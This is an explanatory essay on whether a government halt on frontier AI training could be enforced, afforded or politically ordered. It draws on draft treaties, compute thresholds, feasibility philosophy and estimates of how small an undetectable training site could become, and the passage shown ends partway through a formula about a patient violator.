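# What it means for a halt on frontier AI to become infeasible

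## What a halt on frontier AI would stop, and who would have to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A halt is a binding stop on that work, for a fixed term or with no end date. No government has ordered one, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several proposals, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out a treaty article by article.

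Many people say that governments could halt frontier AI now but will lose the ability later, and some say they have already lost it. These claims are hard to weigh without knowing what the halt would forbid and which countries it would bind, and the drafts differ greatly on both.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In training, the developer starts with random weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each one slightly so that the model's output better fits a huge amount of text and other data. Training usually has two stages. Pre-training gives the model broad abilities from general data, and post-training adapts the pre-trained weights, for instance by rewarding the model for solving problems correctly.

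Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Deployment is making the model available for use, whether to the public or only to the staff of the company that built it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, and the weights are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

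Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip or data center by its FLOP per second. Because chips differ, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The largest known training run, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

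A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a handful, Peter Barnett writes. During training, thousands of chips work on one set of weights and must keep exchanging results, which requires much faster links between them than inference does. The simplest way to get such links is to put the chips in one place, so companies have built very large data centers. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By computing capacity, which depends on the chips as well as the power, the largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's catalogue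 of 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, and the group does not claim to have found every site. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Large AI data centers are used for more than giant training runs. The largest one in 2025 could do more than 20 training runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and doing research and training, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that switched off the big sites would therefore also switch off products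 that around a billion people use. To stop the training but keep the products, it would need someone to check what the chips are doing.

### What a halt could stop

A halt would most obviously target large training runs. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the drafts limit the run's total compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", defends such a threshold as an indirect but objective proxy for danger.

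Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a fixed compute cap, because better data and algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues use a figure in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while Peter Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after four years match what takes about 8×10²⁵ FLOP today. At the sixtyfold rate, it would reach that level in about thirteen months.

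That is the argument for also stopping research that makes training more efficient. Under the kind of agreement discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), companies would have to stop researching frontier capabilities but could keep serving their existing models. The paper leaves it to the negotiators to decide exactly which research to forbid.

A government might instead leave training alone and restrict public release. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets separate conditions for training and deployment. The developer of a model that is strong in two of three respects (autonomy, generality and intelligence) would only have to register it before training. To deploy it, the developer would need independent audits and national authorities' approval of a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major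 harm stays below a set level.

A ban on releasing models would not stop a company from using them internally for AI research. Peter Barnett argues that a model able to do such research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone, with no large training run for anyone to detect. Stopping this means controlling how people use finished models, which is much harder than stopping large training runs. Aguirre's proposal goes some way towards this by limiting anyone running a model, inside or outside a company, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s.

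Pacing, unlike a halt, aims to slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. If Finke is right about data and algorithms, a training compute threshold with no limits on research is a form of pacing, even if its sponsors call it a halt. Finke also imagines an agreement whose cap rises in steps, and recommends a fixed period for a new organisation to work out what conditions should be met before each increase. The distinction between pacing and halting matters less for feasibility. Peter Barnett writes that governments need largely the same machinery to slow AI development as to stop it, because in both cases they must know who is training what. They could manage with much less if they relied on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports, but they would have much weaker assurance.

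### Who would have to agree

A unilateral halt applies to one country, so developers in other countries can continue. A bilateral halt applies to the United States and China, so developers in third countries can continue as far as they are able. A global halt applies to every country able to build frontier AI, so the only work that continues is what the rules permit and what violators manage to hide.

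Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think that a paused leader would keep its lead for longer than these estimates suggest. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what spreads from the leader, and there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. This result comes from a mathematical model and has not been tested, because no leading country has paused.

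In Aguirre's sequence, a halt that starts with a request from the US government could lead to an international agreement. The government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed the limit. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The US government would warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps, and would then negotiate an agreement with China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips.

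Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to join from the start. They expect other countries to follow through a mixture of persuasion, access to AI infrastructure and sanctions. Taiwan's participation matters because its company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but China would hardly accept Taiwan as an ordinary signatory. Scher and colleagues therefore propose an arrangement already used in nuclear arms control, where Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but declares itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors.

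### The MIRI draft treaty

Their draft is a good basis for judging feasibility because it covers training, research and hardware together and defines most of what it forbids in numbers. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the coalition by consensus. A technical body coordinates the inspections, and either council member can veto its decisions.

The treaty's central rule forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, aimed mainly at models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have openly published weights. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can try to prevent anyone from substantially improving the models. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For larger runs within these limits, a developer must report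 the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

To make this enforceable, the treaty requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not practically complete a forbidden run. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours and reach the scale of Grok 4 in about two months. The treaty therefore also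 requires continuous checks on how the large sites use their chips, and tracking of new chips from the factory onwards.

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips and their manufacture. It still allows specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

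The draft treaty would let existing models keep running on monitored chips, but chips would have to be shut down where inspectors could not tell permitted from forbidden work. It allows inference because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing work on superintelligence. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, kept this assumption in his paper a year later. If the assumption is wrong, or becomes wrong, the treaty as drafted controls too little.

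The authors intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They describe their thresholds as best guesses. They believe the design would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but concede that the political will was missing.

### Looser limits

Other proposals share the general plan but set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares them. The table also includes the lower thresholds at which licensing, registration or monitoring would begin.

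| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Oversight of training from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence from 10¹⁷ |
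| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, oversight from 10¹⁸ |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, and Barten listed it as a strict prohibition. The opening phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

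The strictest and loosest limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand, so their immediate effects would be quite different. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would restrict developers to about one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. It would forbid even a repeat of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP that was near the state of the art in August 2025. A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed Grok 4, which took about half that much. But training compute is growing fivefold a year and doubles in about five months, so by late 2026 a limit of 10²⁷ may well be close to the largest runs under way.

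The looser limit is also much easier to police at first. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would need almost four months to exceed a 10²⁷ FLOP limit, and only a few organisations could attempt that. A thousand H100s could exceed a 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under two weeks.

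## Three ways a halt can be infeasible

People call a halt infeasible for three different reasons. Inspectors might not be able to find a thousand H100s before a forbidden training run on them finished. A government that could find the chips might decide that the search and the lost business cost too much, or it might never pass the law. Two people who both call a halt infeasible may therefore agree about very little.

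A halt is unenforceable if governments want it but cannot make violators obey. The test is whether it would work if the governments concerned ordered it and did their best to enforce it. A halt is ruinous if governments could enforce it, but only with losses they would not or could not bear. The test is how large those losses would be and whether governments that want the halt would accept them. A halt is politically impossible if governments could enforce it and bear the losses, but the people with the power to order it will not do so. The test is whether they would try.

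Different evidence bears on each claim. Data on how many chips have been smuggled helps show whether a halt could be enforced, but not whether the US Congress would pass a ban. An election could make a halt politically feasible without making smuggled chips any easier to find. The political claim is also the hardest to define. *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) defines a proposal as feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints. Analysts can identify those constraints when they call something technically or economically infeasible, but they use "political feasibility" much more loosely.

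### Success if someone tries

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, suggest that an action is feasible for a person if they would have a reasonable chance of success on trying. Feasible therefore means more than possible. Nothing in logic or physics stops a person with no medical knowledge from carrying out a successful brain operation, yet it is not feasible. Feasible also doesn't mean likely. In their example, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday and miss his daughter's hockey game. Going is still feasible for him, because nothing prevents him and it would not be hard.

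The enforcement test applies the same idea to governments. It leaves out whether they want a halt, just as the father's laziness doesn't affect whether he could get to the game.

"Reasonable" is vague, however. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives two tests, both of which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes. The first is for whether an outcome is feasible at all. An action passes only if it breaks no hard constraint, a limit that nobody can ever breach, such as a law of logic or nature. The second is for how feasible an outcome is. One outcome is more feasible than another if the people trying to bring it about are more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints. Soft constraints, such as an economic system, an institution or a culture, lower the odds of success and can change over time.

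Lawford-Smith puts this into symbols in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2013). An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent can take an action A that gives O a chance above zero, written P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is the highest P(O | A) among the actions available to any agent. She thinks the degree matters more, because a yes-or-no test lenient enough to avoid excluding feasible outcomes rules out hardly anything.

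No law of nature stops governments from ending all large training runs, and better algorithms or more widely scattered chips would not change that. Anyone who says that a halt is becoming infeasible must therefore mean that a serious attempt at one is becoming less likely to succeed. They also have to say how unlikely success must be before governments should stop counting on a halt, and neither Brennan and Southwood's "reasonable" nor Lawford-Smith's formula supplies a number.

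Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2015), doubts that hard and soft constraints are so distinct. He thinks that money, technology and institutions also have hard limits, though these are difficult to discover. He counts an outcome as infeasible if people could not reach it by converting or investing their current resources in any way open to them. For example, if thousands of people have downloaded a model's published weights, no law of nature prevents them all from deleting their copies, so the constraint is soft. But no government has the resources to ensure that they all do.

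Feasibility also depends on the date. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she could enrol in a class, so speaking it is feasible for her in a few years but not this afternoon. Similarly, governments could order every large data center to switch off next week, but to stop training while keeping AI products running, and to convince a rival that they had done so, they would need chip-monitoring tools, which Peter Barnett writes have yet to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A government that started building them now might have them in time. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before they decide whether to regulate it, because the institutions take a long time to build.

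Reaching a halt is also different from keeping it. Lawford-Smith counts an outcome as feasible only if some action would produce it in a more or less stable way. Wiens argues that stability isn't required, since anyone can balance a spinning top on its point even though a nudge will knock it over. Lawford-Smith suggests avoiding the dispute by including the duration in the outcome. A one-month halt and a twenty-year halt are then separate outcomes with different odds.

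A training compute threshold restricts less the longer a halt lasts, because better methods get more capability from the same compute. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year, it would take a little more than five and a half years for a permitted run to match a run of Grok 4's size that used the methods available when the halt began. If they improve sixtyfold a year, it would take about eighteen months. A five-year halt that relied on this limit alone would last its full term at the slower rate but fail less than a third of the way through at the faster one.

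### What a high price shows

Some philosophers build cost into the definition of feasibility. Southwood's survey *The feasibility issue* (2018) attributes to Juha Räikkä's *The Feasibility Condition in Political Theory* (1998), among others, the view that an outcome is feasible if people can achieve it without undue cost. Southwood thinks this is a mistake, because one can grant that a policy would be extremely costly and still sensibly ask whether it is feasible. There is no point in deliberating about an infeasible proposal, whereas a costly one may still need to be considered because every alternative costs more. People who want a halt think it is a costly proposal of this kind. Peter Barnett, for instance, expects the immediate costs of restraining AI to be smaller than the risks of continuing.

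In ordinary speech, people do confuse high cost with infeasibility. Southwood reports work with Matthew Lindauer in which people tended to resist calling a very costly proposal feasible, but this resistance could disappear once the costs were explicit. It would help to state the costs of a halt explicitly too, instead of calling it infeasible.

Cost still needs its own test, because "ruinous" can describe two different cases. Lawford-Smith treats the absolute limit of a budget, after all possible begging and borrowing, as a hard constraint for as long as it lasts. A state that ran out of money or inspectors could no longer enforce its halt. But a government that sincerely wanted the halt might give it up because of the cost long before that point, and that choice would depend as much on will as on means.

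Governments may also be able to enforce a halt that looks unenforceable if they accept greater economic losses. If states do not trust the devices that monitor chips, Peter Barnett writes, they could as a last resort power the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would make cheating much harder, but it would also make the halt far more expensive, because nobody could run existing models on those chips.

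Hamlin calls actions "co-feasible" if people could carry them all out together. Actions that are each feasible alone may not be co-feasible. Stopping training, keeping AI products on sale and keeping foreign inspectors out of data centers may well be an example. Concluding from this that a halt is infeasible would be a mistake, because a halt might be feasible if one of the other two were given up. Southwood describes the same mistake in climate policy, where people judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because they are thinking of one without higher petrol prices.

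### Unwilling or unable

Peter Barnett defines the option he wants governments to keep as "the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if the leaders of the major powers one day judge the dangers of more capable AI too great to accept. He takes the motive as given and examines whether governments would have the means. His definition therefore bears on the enforcement test. It also bears partly on the cost test, because he distinguishes cases where restraint would be effectively impossible from those where it would be possible at great cost. It does not cover how likely governments are to become that worried, or to act if they do.

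Peter Barnett knows that the will to halt matters, and he lists threats to it, such as public dependence on AI and lobbying by AI companies, as a separate class. These threats fit his definition awkwardly, because a president who believes the risks are unacceptable but fears the voters still has the capacity to impose a halt and is choosing not to use it. One could accept everything Barnett writes about preserving that capacity and still predict that no government will ever use it.

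Lawford-Smith notes that Räikkä distinguished that prediction from infeasibility, since a theory can meet his feasibility condition even when the political will to carry it out is missing. She disregards an agent's own motivation when judging feasibility because, if refusing to do something made it infeasible, people could escape their obligations by refusing. She mentions that someone a few hundred years ago might have asked whether emancipating slaves was feasible, and history has shown that it was. If the slaveholders' unwillingness had counted as inability, the correct answer at the time would have been no, because of their own refusal.

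Southwood and Gilabert (2016) object to defining feasibility as success if one tries. They argue that some agents cannot be brought to try, and that this constrains them as much as any outside obstacle. In his survey, Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and sees someone drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no prospect of his trying. Wiens describes a case without pathology, in which people with good motives may hold back from a cooperative venture because the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their part. He thinks international economic cooperation broke down this way between the world wars.

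A government that refuses to halt frontier AI is unwilling, rather than unable, if new evidence could persuade its leaders. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) discusses Zofia Stemplowska's version of this distinction, in which an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would get the agent to try it and the agent would then probably succeed. Governments do respond to incentives and evidence. Peter Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders who would refuse similar checks on AI today might accept them to avoid a race to catastrophe.

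Wiens's case is stronger. A government that would gladly stop if its rival stopped cannot get the assurance it needs just by wanting it more. But two governments could assure each other if each could inspect the other's chips and trust the result. A halt is politically impossible for now whether governments doubt that it could be enforced or their leaders think the danger is imaginary. Better verification would remove some of the doubt about enforcement, but it would not persuade leaders who see no danger.

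Treating a government as a single person also hides that a halt can be less feasible for one of its members than for the government as a whole. Any member of Congress can vote for a halt, but none can pass one alone. Under Lawford-Smith's rule, an agent's own motivation does not count against feasibility, while other people's motivation is a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve. Colleagues' reluctance therefore makes a halt less feasible for a senator who wants one, but for Congress as a whole the same reluctance shows only unwillingness.

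At the global level, there may be no group of states that can act as a whole. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes in an essay on restraining AI that no international body does for states what a national government does for the companies under it. He is therefore more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones. Lawford-Smith would not call ending global poverty feasible merely because all countries could do it if each played its part. By the same reasoning, a global halt would not be feasible until some group of states had organised itself well enough to act together.

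Carey offers the most practical way to settle the dispute, by letting the answer depend on what the judgement is for. Someone assigning blame should ignore mere unwillingness, because it excuses nobody, but someone predicting what will happen has to count it. Carey imagines activists against capital punishment who know that arguments about expense will move more voters than arguments from human dignity. The activists may blame the voters for this, but it would be irresponsible to plan as if the voters were different. "Politically impossible" is best read as a prediction. It can be true of a halt this year without excusing anyone, and it is little evidence about the year after.

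### When a halt works and frontier AI continues

A government can do everything it set out to do and still fail to achieve its purpose. Lawford-Smith argues that feasibility is relative to an agent. In her example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, but Australia, however willing, can hardly take them in unless he does.

Whether a unilateral halt is feasible also depends on the intended outcome. Let A be a serious attempt by the United States to halt its own developers. The probability of an outcome O given that attempt, P(O | A), may be high if O is that no American company builds a more capable model during the halt, but very low if O is that nobody anywhere does, because the United States doesn't control foreign developers' choices. People who call a US halt feasible often have the first outcome in mind, and people who call it hopeless the second, so both can be right.

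Carlsmith makes the point about companies as well as countries. A cautious actor that wants to restrain itself can "just do it", even if no one else slows down. But if it drops out of the race, those who stay in go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid. A domestic ban on public releases has a similar weakness, because a government could enforce it fairly easily but companies could still use their models internally.

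Which governments we should assume are willing therefore depends on the kind of halt. A bilateral halt between the United States and China is politically impossible if China refuses to sign. If the United States halts alone, China's refusal to join doesn't prevent the halt, but it does much to defeat the halt's purpose. If the two countries try to impose a halt on everyone, a third country's refusal is an enforcement problem.

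### A five-year American halt

Suppose the United States alone forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for five years, both at home and by American companies abroad. It also restricts research into more efficient training but lets existing models keep running.

If the US government tried to enforce a halt, it could very probably stop the largest runs, because only a few companies could attempt one, and they are easy to locate and have a great deal to lose. Washington would not have to satisfy a foreign government, so it could accept less perfect monitoring than a treaty needs. Runs just over the limit need far fewer chips and are harder to catch, and the research ban would be harder still to enforce. Peter Barnett notes that researchers could move to states that do not cooperate, and Winter and Bullock warn that overly restrictive rules may drive AI development to places with less oversight.

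Enforcement would also get harder over time, whatever American researchers did, because foreign laboratories would keep publishing better methods that a violator in the United States could use on a small hidden cluster. The halt would pass the yes-or-no test for all five years, but it would be less likely to hold in the fifth year than in the first.

The United States could probably afford a halt, but it is less clear that it would maintain one. Existing products would stay on sale, which removes much of the immediate loss. The first people hurt would be those who had invested in the expectation of continued progress, and Peter Barnett gives the current building of data centers as an example of such investment. The most painful consequence would be falling behind other countries. The gap would be small at first and grow each year, so a government sincerely committed to the halt in the first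 year might abandon it in the third.

The American government would not try to impose a domestic halt today, and this lack of political will is what makes one infeasible for now. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties but still fairly pessimistic about it, though he thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Part of the government's reluctance comes from concern about China, which an agreement binding both countries would reduce. So a domestic halt, which the government has the most power to impose by itself, may be harder to get ordered than one that needs China's consent.

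If the US government tried to impose a halt and kept trying, it could stop frontier AI development in the United States, but development would continue elsewhere. If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the most capable models would soon be Chinese, and American law would not bind the companies making them, possibly for more than four years.

A US halt could still serve some lesser purposes. The United States could use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", for about as long as the lead lasted. It could also use the halt as an opening offer to China, as Aguirre proposes, and warn that it will resume if others do not stop. A five-year term fixed in law would suit that purpose poorly, because a government that cannot lift its halt early cannot credibly threaten to resume.

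## The view that a halt lasts only while violators can be found

A five-year American halt would be hardest to keep near its end, because by then a violator could do on a small cluster what had once taken a large data center. Some supporters of a halt think this determines how long any halt can last. In their view, governments can enforce one only until a dangerous training run fits into a site that nobody can tell from an ordinary building.

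Koopmanschap and Barten develop this view in *How to Catch a GPU*. They argue that inspectors must control any place with enough computing capacity to break an agreement. For each enforcement measure, they ask how small a site can get before the measure stops working, and they call that size the measure's enforcement breaking point. A halt then lasts until the run that governments most want to prevent can be done at a site smaller than the breaking point of an essential measure.

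### Three jobs for inspectors

Inspectors would have to restrict monitored chips to permitted work, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

A halt is easiest to enforce on monitored chips, because inspectors know where they are and can check each one, even if the forbidden run is small. If every other check fails, someone can cut the power to the whole site. Monitoring costs more as the forbidden runs get smaller, because more owners have enough chips to break the rules.

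New chips come from very few factories. Besides TSMC, production depends on three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. As a last resort, governments could stop production altogether. But Koopmanschap and Barten say a secret factory becomes conceivable if a dangerous run eventually needs only a small number of simpler chips. They think the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters inspectors would by then be looking for, so the search for clusters would fail before the search for factories.

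Inspectors do not know whether any undeclared chips exist. But if the tracking of new chips works, they need to search for them only once, when the agreement starts, because no more chips can reach a hidden site afterwards. The number of chips already hidden on that day therefore limits what a violator can do for as long as the halt lasts.

### What a search would find

Inspectors would begin with records. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and link 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. The limit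 is high, since a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal its location, either. In the data they used, Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large sites and relied on public sources. Its catalogue has since grown but still covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance reliably detects sites above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. Their evidence is a test of a classifier by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centers. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very few, and none of them drew between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test cannot show where in that range detection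 starts to fail.

There is a physical reason to expect failure around that size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but gives off as much heat as a far larger building, so it needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling plant as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

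Searching for smaller data centers also means ruling out more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those figures leave out ordinary businesses with a steady demand of 0.1 megawatts, and the United States alone has millions of them.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out that a determined government had hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The breaking point might therefore be up to ten times higher for a state's secret project than for a careless company. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated.

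They also acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research. That research is good evidence that sites of that size can be detected, but weak evidence that smaller ones can't, because more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find them. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and how governments would respond to a violation. They add that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop enforcement before technical limits do.

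### How fast a dangerous run shrinks

At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass their draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. In a year it would perform about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, more than half the compute used to train Grok 4. Satellites alone therefore could not fully enforce the treaty, and inspectors would also need declarations, records and informants. But a halt fails in its purpose only if a hidden site can train a dangerous model, and nobody knows how much compute that takes.

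Suppose a prohibited training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months. That is about 8×10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.5 times the compute used to train Grok 4. An open site of that size is ten times larger than the smallest that satellites reliably detect. How long that margin lasts depends mainly on algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln g years. That is about 25 months if g is 3 and about 7 months if g is 60, the two ends of Peter Barnett's range.

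The two rates come from different kinds of study. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate leaves out post-training, which has improved a great deal since.

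Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, produced the sixtyfold figure in December 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across scores was sixteenfold a year and the weighted average about sixtyfold. The individual rates ran from about twofold to 30,000-fold. One commenter thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at sixteenfold and the weighted average fell to forty-four-fold. For the following year Scher expected about twentyfold, with an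 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

Scher's post measures how quickly others can repeat what a leading model has already done. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on data that the leading model generates. Someone secretly reproducing Grok 4 during a halt would have these advantages, but someone trying to build a model more capable than any in existence would not. The sixtyfold rate is therefore probably too fast for the second case, which worries supporters of a halt most.

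More recent estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms. Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, pools four measures and is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Half of its weight is on the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which is not quite what matters for a hidden training run.

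| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | From 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | From 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months |
| Scher and colleagues, working figure | 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

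Better chips also shrink the site, though counting in H100-equivalents hides this. The cooling plant and power lines needed depend on megawatts, and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. If compute per watt improved as fast, and methods improved threefold a year, the example run would drop below 10 megawatts in about 18 months, instead of 25 with better methods alone. Most of this effect would come before a halt begins. After that, if inspectors tracked new chips, a hidden site would have to use old ones.

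The other threat is training spread over many sites, each of which could be too small to find while their combined compute far exceeded the limit. Slow links between distant sites have so far hindered this, but Peter Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods. A 2026 paper he cites describes pre-training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. He suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He expects monitoring smaller clusters to make chip tracking more intrusive, and thinks a competent adversary might evade detection by internet providers.

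Better enforcement tools may arrive too late to help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the compute needed for a given training run fell threefold each year over that period, a run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 15 to 240. Chips already in hidden sites would not have the new meters.

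### A patient violator

The number of chips a run needs also depends on how long its owner is willing to wait. A run that takes three months on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take thirty months on 10,000 and twenty-five years on 1,000. A violator willing to wait thirty months could therefore do the example run today at a site no larger than the breaking point.

It could finish sooner by waiting before it starts, because methods improve in the meantime. Suppose it has 10,000 H100-equivalents, waits t months, and then trains with the best methods available at that point. If methods improve threefold a year, it finishes after

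T = t + 30 × 3^(−t/12) months.

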